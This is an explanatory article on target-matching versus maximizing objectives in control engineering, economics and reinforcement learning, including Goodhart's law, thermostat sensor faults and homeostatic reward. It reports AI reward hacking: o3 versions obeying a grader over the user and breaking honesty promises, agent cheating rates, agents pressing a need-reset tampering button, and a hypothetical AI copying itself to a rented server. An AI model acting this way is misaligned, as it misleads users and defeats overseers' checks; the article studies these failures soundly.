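# Target-matching objectives in control, economics and machine learning

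## Maximizing a measure, matching a target, and gaming

A target-matching objective is an instruction to bring a measured quantity to a stated value, range or distribution. A maximizing objective is an instruction to make the quantity as large as possible. For example, someone who wants a warm room could tell a heating system to make the room as hot as possible, and a heater that followed the instruction would run at full power indefinitely. The same person could instead ask for 21 degrees, in which case the heater should switch off once the room gets there. They could also ask for the temperatures over the next 24 hours to have the same distribution as on a normal day, with so many hours near 17 degrees, so many near 21 and the usual scatter in between. Whether the heater meets this last target depends on the whole day's readings, not on any single one.

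People heat a room to a comfortable temperature, not as hot as possible, but goals in management, economics and machine learning are often stated as quantities to maximize. A salesperson's pay rises with every sale, and training pushes an AI system towards the highest score its grader will give. Such a measure can differ from what people want, and pushing harder to maximize it tends to increase the difference. Engineers, central banks and AI researchers have all adopted rules that aim for a target value instead, often for reasons unrelated to this problem, such as stability. Examining whether these rules also weaken the incentive to exploit a faulty measure requires some notation.

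### Proxy, true value and error

Consider a firm that hires by a written test. It wants able staff and sees only scores. Let V be the true value, meaning what the firm really wants (ability). Let U be the proxy, the measure on which the hiring rule acts (the score). The proxy's error, X, is whatever separates them, such as luck on the day or a knack for tests:

U = V + X

A maximizer is a rule that picks the option with the highest expected proxy. A candidate can come top through high ability, high luck or some of each, so a search for the highest U is also a search for high X. The simplest case shows how large the effect is. Suppose that ability and luck vary independently across candidates, that each follows a bell curve (a normal distribution), and that all scores count from the average. Among candidates with score u, the mean ability is

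E[V | U = u] = u · var(V) / (var(V) + var(X))

and luck makes up the rest of u. If the two variances are equal, people who score 20 points above average owe 10 of those points to ability and 10 to luck, on average. A firm that tests ten times as many people will see a higher top score, and the winner will also have had more luck.

The top scorer is still the firm's best bet here, but the firm will be disappointed. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents, point out that a Bayesian estimate removes this predictable disappointment by discounting each score for the noise it probably contains. Sometimes it also improves the choice. In their example, the true value V has variance 1 and the error is either +10 or −10, with even odds. An option with a reading of 11.3 almost certainly has a true value of 1.3, while one with a reading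 of −8.2 almost certainly has a true value of 1.8. The second option is better, but a maximizer that uses raw readings picks the first. The Bayesian correction depends on knowing how the errors behave. Demski and Garrabrant warn that the calculation is very often intractable, and that the assumed probabilities may not fit the world.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak case, in which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong case, in which it does harm. They prove that which case occurs depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how likely very large errors are. In the bell-curve example, ability keeps rising with the score. If the error has a long tail, so that enormous errors are far more common than under a bell curve, an enormous score may mostly reflect an enormous error.

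### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

The general name for this breakdown is Goodhart's law, which in its modern form holds that a measure stops being reliable once people turn it into a target. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits the modern phrasing to Strathern in 1997; the economist Charles Goodhart's original remark, from 1975, was about monetary policy. "Target" here means anything people are under pressure to improve, whether by maximizing it or by bringing it to a stated level. The law therefore appears to apply to target-matching rules too, and any claim that these rules are exempt needs an argument.

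*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. The regressional mechanism is the selection effect from the hiring example, in which selecting on a proxy also selects on its noise. A coach who drafts basketball players by height alone gets a team that plays somewhat worse than the coach expected from its height.

In the extremal mechanism, pressure on the proxy moves the system into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal fails. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, so a reading near the top of the scale comes with more damage than one would expect from the pattern at lower speeds. The causal mechanism arises when the intervention itself changes the link. If planners use a model of wind speeds to place many windmills in one area, the windmills may slow the wind.

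The adversarial mechanism involves another agent with goals of its own. The French authorities in colonial Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, assuming that a tail meant a dead rat. Rat catchers cut off the tails and let the rats go so they would breed and supply more tails.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects to this grouping on the grounds that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional effect does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection matters for target-matching because a rule could cope well with luck and still offer no protection against people who change their behaviour to earn a reward. Luck affects a test score whether or not anyone responds to the test, whereas the rat catchers changed their behaviour because of the bounty.

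Demski and Garrabrant add that the mechanisms tend to appear in order as optimization power increases: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. A rule that optimizes less strongly may therefore avoid the worst of them, but stopping short of the maximum is not enough. In Manheim and Garrabrant's formal model, the regulator accepts every state whose proxy reaches some threshold c rather than maximizing the proxy, and this selection alone produces both regressional and extremal effects when c is high. For example, if a firm hires everyone who scores above 95 out of 100, those scores will owe a good deal to luck.

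### Three families of target-matching rule

A heater set to 21 degrees is an example of setpoint regulation. A feedback controller measures a quantity, compares it with a setpoint (the target value) and acts on the difference. It corrects in both directions if it has the equipment, heating a cold room and cooling a hot one, and it keeps measuring for as long as it runs.

Aspiration-level rules apply mostly to one-off choices. The decision-maker sets an aspiration level, which is a level or range of the outcome that counts as good enough. Satisficing means accepting an option that meets this level without looking for the best one. The rule doesn't determine which acceptable option to take, so that depends on chance, another preference, or the order in which offers arrive.

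Distribution matching requires outcomes to occur with specified frequencies, like those of the temperatures on the normal day. It allows unusual outcomes, such as a very warm hour, about as often as they occur on the normal day. A day with a constant temperature would not match, even if that temperature were comfortable.

### Reward, policy, fine-tuning and KL divergence

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. The training process assigns a number, called the reward, to what the system does. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action or output in each situation, and training adjusts it to make high-reward outputs more probable. A language model is a policy in which the situation is the text it receives and the output is its reply. Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further for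 a narrower purpose, such as giving helpful answers or writing working code.

The reward in fine-tuning is a proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys its three main sources: a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer, an AI judge, and an automatic check such as a unit test for code. In each case a simple score replaces a much richer set of wishes, and quite different outputs can earn the same score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated one may score the same if the checker reads only the final answer. Wang and colleagues call it reward hacking when optimization shifts probability towards outputs that maximize the proxy reward while degrading the true one.

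KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) · ln( P(i) / Q(i) )

and it is zero when the two are equal. Suppose that a model answers a certain question "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and that after fine-tuning it answers "yes" nine times in ten. The divergence of the new policy from the old is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37. A model that always answers "yes" has moved further, to ln 2, or about 0.69. The order of the two distributions matters: measured from the old policy to the nine-in-ten policy, the divergence is about 0.51, and from the old policy to the one that always answers "yes" it is infinite, because the new policy gives no probability to an answer that the old one gave half the time.

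Developers can subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward, which discourages the model from drifting far from the reference distribution, the original model's distribution of outputs. Alternatively, they can specify a target distribution and train the model to bring its divergence from that target towards zero.

### Matching as maximizing closeness

One can object that target-matching is not distinct from maximization, because it can be written as maximization. Demski and Garrabrant observe that most optimization amounts to choosing an input that scores highly under some function. Holding U at a value c is the same as maximizing −(U − c)², and matching a distribution is the same as maximizing the negative of a divergence. So if maximizing a score causes gaming, describing the score as a target does not prevent it.

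The objection is correct, so the shape of the score matters. A target-matching rule can have an interior optimum, meaning the best value of the proxy lies within its range rather than at the far end. The optimum can also be attainable, so a system that reaches it has nothing left to gain.

When the score is the proxy V + X (true value plus error), each extra unit of error adds one unit to the score, however high the score already is. When the score is −(V + X − c)², its rate of change with respect to X is 2(c − V − X), which is positive below the target c, zero at the target and negative above it. A person or system that has reached the target therefore gains nothing by inflating the proxy further. Below the target, though, a unit of error raises the score as much as a unit of true value does, so a salesperson five sales short of a quota has an incentive to invent five sales if that is easier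 than making them.

An interior target also limits how much error selection introduces. In the bell-curve example, options whose proxy equals c have an average error of c · var(X) / (var(V) + var(X)), where c is measured from the mean. This average stays the same however many options are searched, provided nothing else favours those with larger errors among the options that meet the target. With a maximizer, the winning score and its error both rise as the search widens. An ordinary target also keeps the system in ordinary states, where instruments such as a wind gauge still work.

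Both properties can fail. A heater set to 60 degrees in a house it can never warm above 30 runs at full power all day, as a maximizer would. A target that the system can reach but never verify causes a different problem. If the system is instructed to maximize the probability that the room is at 21 degrees, a second thermometer raises that probability a little, and so does a third. This certainty-seeking brings back open-ended maximization, because the system can keep using more resources to make it more probable that the target is met.

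### Accidental errors and knowing exploitation

So far X has been a fixed property of each option, which the rule comes across by chance as it searches. Something close to this happened at OpenAI. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models began to put goblins, gremlins and similar creatures into their answers, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 percent. The cause was a reward signal used to train an optional "Nerdy" style. The signal was meant to pick out good answers, but it happened to favour creature metaphors. That style accounted for 2.5 percent of responses and 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, and the habit spread to other styles. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company retired the style, removed the signal and filtered creature words out of training data. Nobody intended the error, and the model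 did not need to know that the signal existed, because training made the outputs that scored well more common.

An agent that knows the rule can produce X on purpose, in whatever amount the rule requires. Gaming means improving the proxy, or meeting its target, in ways that do not serve the true value. Tampering is gaming by changing the sensor, record or reward signal itself. The formula for average error does not apply when the agent knows the rule, because it assumes that errors do not depend on the rule. A modest target may even be easier to fake than a more ambitious one.

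*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) documents such behaviour in intermediate versions of OpenAI's language model o3, taken from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. In one transcript, the user asks for an odd number, but a block of metadata shows that the grader rewards even ones. The model explicitly sets the user's request aside and follows the grader. The optimum was easy to attain, since any even number would earn the reward, but this did not stop the model from disregarding the request.

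Højmark and colleagues hand-picked that transcript, so it shows only that the behaviour occurs. Their main experiment measures how much a model's beliefs about its grader affect what it does. A model that does what its developers intend and a model that pursues the grader's approval act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the same model on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent when they said it rewards honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so more training had made the model more responsive to its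 beliefs about the grader.

Rates of cheating vary widely among current models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports the share of runs in which AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives Gray Swan's figures as 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google DeepMind's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs.

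A ceiling on the score can also make cheating harder to find. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organization that tests AI systems, describes how it searched for cheating by o3. On one set of tasks, its staff looked for abnormally high scores and read those runs by hand. That method didn't work on another set, where no score could exceed 1 and many tasks were pass or fail, because a pass gained by cheating gets the same score as a legitimate one. For those tasks, METR had to use a second model to read o3's output and flag suspicious runs.

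## A thermostat with a misplaced sensor

A room thermostat is a simple target-matching rule. Its proxy U is the temperature sensor's reading, and the true value V is the room's temperature. The thermostat has no information about its sensor, so all its errors are accidental, and simple arithmetic gives their size.

### Proportional and integral action

Suppose that it is 5 degrees outdoors and that each kilowatt of heating eventually makes the room 4 degrees warmer. The heater can supply up to 8 kilowatts, enough for 37 degrees. The setpoint is 21, which takes 4 kilowatts, but nobody has given the controller that figure. It works only from the gap e, the setpoint minus the reading. (Engineers call this the error, a word that here stays reserved for X.)

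Proportional action makes the heater's power proportional to the gap: power = kp · e. With a gain kp of 1 kilowatt per degree, this rule never gets the room to 21, because at 21 the gap and the power would both be zero and the room would cool. The temperature T settles where the heat supplied balances the heat lost:

T = 5 + 4 · (21 − T), so T = 17.8

In general, the remaining gap is g / (1 + K · kp), where g is the gap with the heating off (16 degrees here) and K is the warming per kilowatt (4 degrees here). Raising the gain kp to 4 would cut the remaining gap from 3.2 degrees to 0.9, but high gains can make a system oscillate. In an example from *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020), gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave 50, 33 and 17 percent of a change in the setpoint uncorrected, and a gain of 8 makes the system unstable.

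Integral action removes the remaining gap by adding up the gap over time:

power = kp · e + ki · ∫ e dt

While the reading is too low, the integral grows and the power rises with it. Åström and Murray prove that if this controller reaches a steady state, the gap there is zero. When the power and the gap are both constant, the integral must have stopped changing, which happens only when the gap is zero. The proof assumes only that a steady state exists, so the process need not be linear. In the room, the integral term ends up supplying all 4 kilowatts. Most industrial controllers belong to this family, which also includes a third, seldom used term that responds to how fast the gap is changing. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals and paper, in which 97 percent of the regulatory controllers were of this type.

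### A lamp beside the sensor

The proof is about the reading, not the room. If someone puts a lamp next to the sensor and warms it by 3 degrees, then U = V + 3. Integral action brings U to 21, and the room settles at

V = 21 − 3 = 18

The gains kp and ki do not appear in this result. A better-tuned controller gets the room to 18 degrees sooner and holds it there more steadily, but the room is still 3 degrees too cold. The true error equals the sensor's bias and doesn't grow as the tuning improves.

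Only the sensor's bias near the setpoint matters. If the setpoint is 21 degrees, a sensor that is accurate there but very inaccurate above 30 does no harm, because the controller keeps the room out of the range where the sensor fails. Controlling to a setpoint therefore protects against the extremal mechanism of Goodhart's law.

The controller also has no way to change X, since its only output is the heater's power. If it could also switch the lamp, and were designed to meet the setpoint with the least electricity, it would use the lamp, because a 40-watt lamp raises the reading by 3 degrees and the heater needs 750 watts to do the same. With a few more lamps, the controller could meet its setpoint in an almost unheated room. The target still caps the false warmth at 16 degrees, the whole gap, whereas a maximizer would switch on every lamp. For the person in the room, a 16-degree error is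 still as bad as having no heating.

### A sensor stuck at 15

A broken sensor that reads 15 degrees whatever the temperature leaves a permanent gap of 6. Take kp = 1 and let the integral term add half a kilowatt per hour for each degree of gap, starting from zero. Proportional action calls for 6 kilowatts, and the integral term adds 3 more every hour. After 40 minutes the sum passes the heater's limit of 8 kilowatts. After ten hours the controller is calling for 36 kilowatts, the heater is still giving 8, and the room is close to 37 degrees. (A sensor stuck at 25 would have the opposite effect: the heater would shut off and the room would cool to 5.)

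Windup is the growth of the integral while the heater is at its limit, and its effects outlast the fault. If someone repairs the sensor after ten hours, the reading jumps to 37 and the gap to −16. The heater still runs at full power for another 45 minutes, because the integral term is 30 kilowatts and has to fall to 24 before the sum drops below 8. Åström and Murray simulate windup in a car on cruise control that meets a hill too steep for its engine. The throttle opens fully and the integral builds up while the car is slow. The car gets back to the set speed 20 seconds after the start of the hill, but the throttle stays fully open and the car overshoots. It takes about another 15 seconds to settle.

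The standard remedy, anti-windup, feeds the difference between commanded and actual power back into the integral. This keeps the command close to the heater's limit, so the controller can respond as soon as the gap changes sign. Anti-windup only speeds up the recovery, though. With a sensor stuck at 15, the gap never changes sign, so the heater still runs at full power.

A heater set to an unreachable 60 degrees runs at full power, as it does when its sensor is stuck. If every achievable reading U is below the target c, the score −(U − c)² rises with U, so the best action is the one that gives the highest reading. With the sensor stuck below the setpoint of 21 degrees, no action changes U, so the score favours none of them. The heater still reaches full power because the control rule adds power as long as a gap remains. In both cases the target is bounded, but only the size of the heater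 limits the power.

Skogestad (2023), in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, gives a design rule for this situation: an input that may reach its limit should control only a variable that the plant can run without controlling. The engineer therefore decides in advance which targets to give up when some become unattainable.

### A penalty on effort

Another approach is to charge the controller for effort. In linear-quadratic control, the standard method, the engineer assumes that the system responds linearly and chooses the inputs that minimize a weighted sum of squared gaps and squared efforts over time. For the room at steady state, with power p and a weight ρ on effort, the cost is

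(g − K · p)² + ρ · p²

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives p = K · g / (K² + ρ), which leaves a gap of ρ · g / (K² + ρ). The power is therefore K/ρ times the remaining gap. In this simple case, the best penalized rule is proportional control with a gain of K/ρ, so a heavier penalty means a weaker response.

| Weight ρ | Gain (kW per degree) | Room, working sensor | Power, sensor stuck at 15 | Room, sensor stuck at 15 |
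|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20.1 °C | 8 kW (the limit) | 37 °C |
| 4 | 1 | 17.8 °C | 6 kW | 29 °C |
| 16 | 0.25 | 13.0 °C | 1.5 kW | 11 °C |

The penalty stops the power from growing over time but makes temperature control less accurate. A weight of 1 keeps the room within a degree of the setpoint in normal use but gives no protection when the sensor fails. A weight of 16 prevents overheating but leaves the room at 13 degrees on an ordinary day. The power still rises in proportion to the gap. With a weight of 4 and a setpoint of 60, the formula gives 11 kilowatts, which is more than the heater can supply.

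The engineer can improve the trade-off by penalizing departures from the usual 4 kilowatts instead of power itself. On a 5-degree day the room then reaches exactly 21 degrees, and with a penalty weight of 16 a stuck sensor raises it only to 27. But when it is −5 outdoors, the same controller heats the room only to 16 degrees, because reaching 21 takes more than 4 kilowatts and the penalty discourages the increase. Åström and Murray point out that a fixed term of this kind requires exact knowledge of the process, which engineers usually lack. Integral action would restore the accuracy, but windup can occur in any controller that uses integral action.

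### Choosing what to hold constant

The thermostat's target of 21 degrees was chosen in advance. The operator of a chemical plant wants low costs, but the temperatures and flows that minimize cost change with the raw material and the state of the equipment. The operator can keep recalculating the optimum with a computer model. Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad (2022), in *Real-Time optimization as a feedback control problem*, report that industry uses this method less than one would expect, partly because good models are expensive and partly because the software must wait for the plant to settle before it can update its model. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that if disturbances are frequent, the plant runs at a loss during the wait.

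In *Plantwide control*, Skogestad (2000) looks instead for a variable that operators can hold at a constant setpoint with little loss compared with continuous optimization. Control is self-optimizing if the loss is acceptable without recalculating the setpoint after each disturbance. In *Near-optimal operation by self-optimizing control*, Skogestad (2004) gives everyday examples, including a central bank that holds inflation near a target and a baker who keeps the oven at 200 degrees. The baker wants a good cake rather than a particular temperature, but keeping the oven temperature constant corrects for changes in gas pressure that would otherwise spoil the cake.

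The loss L is the actual cost minus the lowest cost possible under the same disturbance. Let J be the cost, p an input such as a valve position, d a disturbance and p* the best input given d. At p* the slope of the cost is zero, so for small deviations only the squared term remains:

L = ½ · J″ · (p − p*)²

where J″ is the curvature of the cost, meaning how sharply it rises on either side of the optimum. The next step is to find p. Let c be the variable that the controller holds constant, with all quantities counted from their normal values, so that the setpoint is zero. It responds to the input and the disturbance as c = G · p + H · d, and its sensor reads c + n, where n is the measurement error. Holding the reading at zero gives p = −(H · d + n) / G. In a perfectly run plant, c would not stay at zero but would move with the disturbance, to some value F · d, which requires p* = (F · d −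 H · d) / G. Subtracting one from the other and substituting the result gives

L = ½ · J″ · ((F · d + n) / G)²

The survey *Self-Optimizing Control* (Jäschke, Cao and Kariwala, 2017) derives the version for many variables. The formula has a term for each of two faults. The first, n, is measurement error, like the one caused by the lamp beside the sensor. The second, F · d, is how far the disturbance has moved the best setpoint from the one in use. Both are divided by G, so they matter less when c responds strongly to the input.

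Skogestad works through a small example with cost J = (p − d)², so that J″ = 2 and the best input always equals the disturbance. Both d and n can be anything between −1 and 1. There are three candidates for the variable to hold at zero:

| Variable held at zero | G | F | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 · (p − d) | 0.1 | 0 | (1 / 0.1)² = 100 |
| 20 · p | 20 | 20 | (21 / 20)² = 1.10 |
| 10 · p − 5 · d | 10 | 5 | (6 / 10)² = 0.36 |

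A proxy can be a poor variable to regulate even when its target is correct. The first candidate is zero exactly when the plant is at its optimum, whatever the disturbance, so with a perfect sensor it would give no loss. But it responds so weakly to the input that a measurement error of 1 moves the input by 10, which makes it by far the worst of the three.

Skogestad shows that, for small disturbances and perfect sensors, a suitable combination of measurements brings the loss to zero if there are at least as many independent measurements as inputs and disturbances together. With real sensors, combining measurements still helps up to a point, but it can't eliminate the loss because each extra sensor adds its own error. The formula also treats the error n as independent of the setpoint. That is reasonable for a thermometer, but not for a plant operator who reports the readings and earns a bonus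 for keeping them on target.

### Why the objective itself makes a bad setpoint

Regulating the desired quantity directly can fail when conditions change. Skogestad tests this approach on a model of a chemical reactor in which substance A turns into B, the product, and B then turns into waste. The longer the material stays in the reactor, the more B it contains, up to a peak after which B turns into waste faster than it forms. Under normal conditions the peak is 20 percent B. If the feed becomes less rich in A, the peak falls to 15 percent, and a setpoint of 20 percent becomes unattainable.

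The consequences are worse than for the heater. A controller that fills the reactor further whenever B is below 20 percent will fill it past the peak. The share of B then falls further below 20 percent, so the controller keeps filling. At nine times the best level, the model's equations give 5.4 percent B, whereas a maximizer that tracked the peak would have stopped at 15 percent. Of the eight options tested, holding constant the average time that material spends in the reactor gave the smallest average loss, 0.10 percentage points of B. Skogestad also warns that the loss generally can't be used to tell when a setpoint is about to become infeasible.

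Skogestad generalizes this into a rule never to hold constant the cost itself, or any variable that reaches a maximum or minimum at the optimum. A setpoint beyond the extreme is unattainable, and one short of it is ambiguous because the variable takes that value on both sides of the optimum. A marathon runner who holds a constant speed has in effect fixed a finishing time and may be unable to keep to it, whereas one who holds a constant heart rate can slow down on hills. Skogestad applies similar reasoning to business indicators such as accidents or energy use per unit produced. Firms should keep these near the levels of successful competitors rather than minimize them, because the last reductions cost more than they are worth.

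The more recent *Generalized Global Self-Optimizing Control for Chemical Processes* (2026) looks for variables that work over a plant's whole operating range, not only near its normal state. It calls a variable perfect if holding it constant is optimal and a feedback controller can do so, which makes attainability part of the definition. The definition leaves out measurement noise, which ruined the first candidate in the small example.

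### Extremum-seeking control

Some controllers maximize a measured quantity rather than hold it at a target. *Extremum Seeking Control* (Oliveira, 2026) traces this method, called extremum seeking, to 1922, when the French engineer Maurice LeBlanc proposed it for electric railways. According to *Extremum seeking from 1922 to 2010*, an early paper in English, by Draper and Li in 1951, used it to find the ignition timing that gives an engine the most power.

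The controller adds a small, regular wobble to its input x and watches the measured output h. For a wobble of size a,

h(x + a · sin ωt) ≈ h(x) + a · h′(x) · sin ωt

Below the peak, the output rises and falls in step with the wobble, and above the peak it moves the opposite way. Multiplying the output by sin ωt and averaging over time leaves a · h′(x) / 2, which estimates the slope without a model of the system. The controller moves x in the direction of the slope until the slope is zero. As Oliveira recounts, Krstic and Wang proved in 2000 that the system converges to within a neighbourhood of the optimum, and that the designer can make this neighbourhood as small as desired.

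Measurement errors affect this method differently from a thermostat. If the measured output is V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error, the controller stops where the slopes of V and X cancel. A constant bias, the equivalent of the lamp, has no slope and does no harm, but an error that changes with the input moves the stopping point. Take an engine whose true power is 100 − (x − 20)² kilowatts when the timing is x degrees, and a sensor that over-reads by 2 kilowatts for each degree. The controller settles at 21 degrees and loses 1 kilowatt. If the sensor over-reads by 20 kilowatts per degree, the controller settles at 30 degrees, where the reading is at its highest but the true power is zero. In a regulator, by contrast, a constant bias shifts the result by the full amount of the bias, while errors away from the setpoint don't affect where it settles.

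The two methods often work together, and Skogestad lists extremum seeking as one way to find the setpoints that ordinary controllers then hold. A person or program still maximizes in such a plant, but in a slower layer. Skogestad says this layer recomputes setpoints perhaps once an hour or once a day, and notes that it may simply be an engineer, who has time to notice that a proposed setpoint is absurd.

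The methods also overlap. For Skogestad, the ideal variable to hold constant is the slope of the cost, with a setpoint of zero. A controller that does this has a fixed, attainable target and corrects in both directions, like any thermostat. But it also seeks the minimum of the measured cost, so an error in that measure leads it to the wrong setting, as it would any optimizer.

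## Reinforcement-learning agents rewarded for satisfying needs

A thermostat follows a control rule that an engineer wrote in advance, and it can only turn the heater up or down. A reinforcement-learning agent learns its rule from reward, and some of its actions may change the proxy directly, as if the thermostat could warm its sensor by switching on the lamp beside it. Some researchers model such agents' reward on hunger and thirst, so an agent stops earning reward once it has satisfied its needs.

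### Reward as a fall in drive

Animals keep their temperature, blood sugar and other internal quantities within narrow limits, a process that biologists call homeostasis. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, use it to define reward. Each internal quantity hᵢ has a setpoint hᵢ*, and the drive D measures how far the animal is from its setpoints:

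D(h) = ( Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

The constants n and m determine how steeply the drive rises as the gaps widen. The reward for a step is the fall in drive:

r(t) = D(t) − D(t+1)

If body temperature is the only variable, with n = 2 and m = 1, the drive is the squared gap between the animal's temperature and its setpoint. An animal that is two degrees too cold has a drive of 4. Warming by one degree lowers the drive to 1, which gives a reward of 3. Warming by a second degree gives a reward of 1. A third degree takes the animal past its setpoint and gives a reward of −1.

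Over T steps, each intermediate drive appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the rewards telescope:

(D(0) − D(1)) + (D(1) − D(2)) + … + (D(T−1) − D(T)) = D(0) − D(T)

Drive is never negative, so the total reward can't exceed D(0), the drive at the start. An agent can't increase its total reward by getting cold in order to warm up again, because the negative reward for getting cold cancels the positive reward for warming up.

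This sum depends only on where the agent starts and ends. An animal that almost freezes and then recovers would earn the same total as one that stayed comfortable. Keramati and Gutkin show that discounting solves this problem. If a reward t steps ahead counts for only γᵗ of its value, with γ a little below 1, the total becomes

D(0) − (1 − γ) · [D(1) + γ·D(2) + … + γ^(T−2)·D(T−1)] − γ^(T−1)·D(T)

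The agent still maximizes a total that cannot exceed D(0), since everything after that term is subtracted, but now every moment of unmet need lowers the total. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, among paths that end at the setpoint, the one with the most discounted reward also has the least discounted deviation.

### The safety case for bounded needs

Roland Pihlakas argues in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* that goals of this kind would make AI systems safer. The central claim is that excess harms the same variable the agent pursues. Overeating, for example, is bad for an animal's nutrition, regardless of its effect on the animal's other needs. Pihlakas considers this stricter than "mild optimisation" because the agent must actively avoid having too much, not just stop trying for more.

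Pihlakas also wants agents to have several needs at once, since drinking a lot doesn't make up for having no food. Penalizing the squared gap for each need makes one large gap worse than several small ones with the same total. For example, gaps of 3 and 3 give a penalty of 18, while gaps of 0 and 6 give 36, so an agent does worse if it fully meets one need and neglects the other. An agent told to make 100 paperclips would make roughly that many and then rest. It would also have little reason to resist people who changed its targets, because its design assumes that targets change.

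The essay lists several open problems. An agent with a need it can never satisfy would spend all its effort on that need, like a heater set to an unreachable 60 degrees, so the agent must be able to give up on some needs. Safety goals need limits too, or an agent might use all its resources checking that it had done no harm.

A commenter on Pihlakas's essay raises another problem. Suppose an AI has the goal of keeping exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, but is too lazy to build a fortress around them. It could rent a server and run a copy of its own code with the laziness removed, and the copy would keep working to make the count of 100 more certain. Pihlakas agrees that something like this could happen, but replies that the copy would not be free, that no powerful agent should have only one goal, and that homeostasis is necessary for safety but not sufficient. This reply does not solve the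 problem of certainty-seeking for an agent with a single bounded goal.

Pihlakas's argument is mostly about incentives, meaning what an agent would gain by acting in a certain way. But training does not always produce an agent that follows its incentives.

### An agent that can reset its own needs

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether capping a reward protects it from tampering. The experiments use MiniGrid, a collection of small grid puzzles. In DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it must pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The agent sees only a seven-by-seven window of the grid and has seven possible actions. Failure earns nothing, and success at step t earns 1 − 0.9 · t/T, where T is the step limit, so a quick solution earns almost 1.

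Metoyer added a second reward based on three needs: to explore, grasp objects and open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and grows a little at every step. A new view lowers the need to explore by 0.1, while picking up a key or opening a door completely satisfies the corresponding need. The drive is the sum of the squared needs, so it starts at 3 · 0.5² = 0.75, and no policy can earn more than that from satisfying needs. Because a need can't fall below zero, the agent can't overshoot, so the experiment tests the cap on reward but not Pihlakas's claim about excess.

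The seventh action normally does nothing in these puzzles. In some runs, Metoyer made it reset all three needs to zero. Using it is tampering, because it changes the record from which the program calculates the reward. Pressing this button on the first step earns the full 0.75 at once. After that, the agent loses reward as the needs grow back, and further presses only recover what it has lost.

The agents learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Each run trained a new agent for two million steps, and Metoyer counted the puzzle as solved if the agent succeeded at least 90 percent of the time in the last tenth of training. With the reset action, agents solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. They solved KeyCorridor in 0 of 20 runs with the reset action and all 20 without it.

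The reward function did not favour this outcome. An agent that fails the puzzle can earn at most 0.75, however often it tampers. Metoyer searched for good solutions on 200 layouts of each puzzle and found that an agent could earn at least 1.46 on every one of them by pressing the button once or twice and also solving the puzzle. The trained DoorKey agents earned about 0.7, which is 93 to 96 percent of the cap but less than half of what was available. The optimal policy tampers a little and still does its job, so the failure lies with the learner and not with the optimum. (Metoyer made this check after the experiments, and it assumes an agent that can see the whole grid.)

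The agents' policies stayed close to random, and they did not press the button compulsively either. Entropy, a measure of how random a policy is, had medians between 1.84 and 1.94 in the four DoorKey settings, where choosing among the seven actions uniformly at random gives 1.95. When needs grew by 1/160 per step, the agents pressed the button on 6 to 10 percent of steps, less than the 14 percent expected by chance, but when needs grew four times as fast, they pressed it on 19 to 27 percent. Metoyer therefore concludes that PPO failed to learn the puzzle, which is a safer description than that it learned to tamper.

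Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. An agent that acts at random presses the button about 91 times in a 640-step episode, which is enough to keep its needs low and collect most of the cap, so it has little left to gain from the button. The frequent small rewards from pressing may also make it harder to learn from the rare reward for reaching the goal. The training records fit this account. The agent reached the goal at least once in 79 of the 80 DoorKey runs, but it had begun to learn how to get there in only 7 of the 77 that went on to fail.

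The needs helped as long as the agent could not reset them. In one DoorKey setting, agents given only the puzzle's own reward solved it in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the three needs raised this to 20 of 20, but also adding the reset action lowered it to 1 of 20, which was worse than having no needs.

### Charging for the reset

Metoyer then made the agent pay for each press, in the same DoorKey setting:

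| Price per press | Runs solved | Share of steps spent pressing | Median episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
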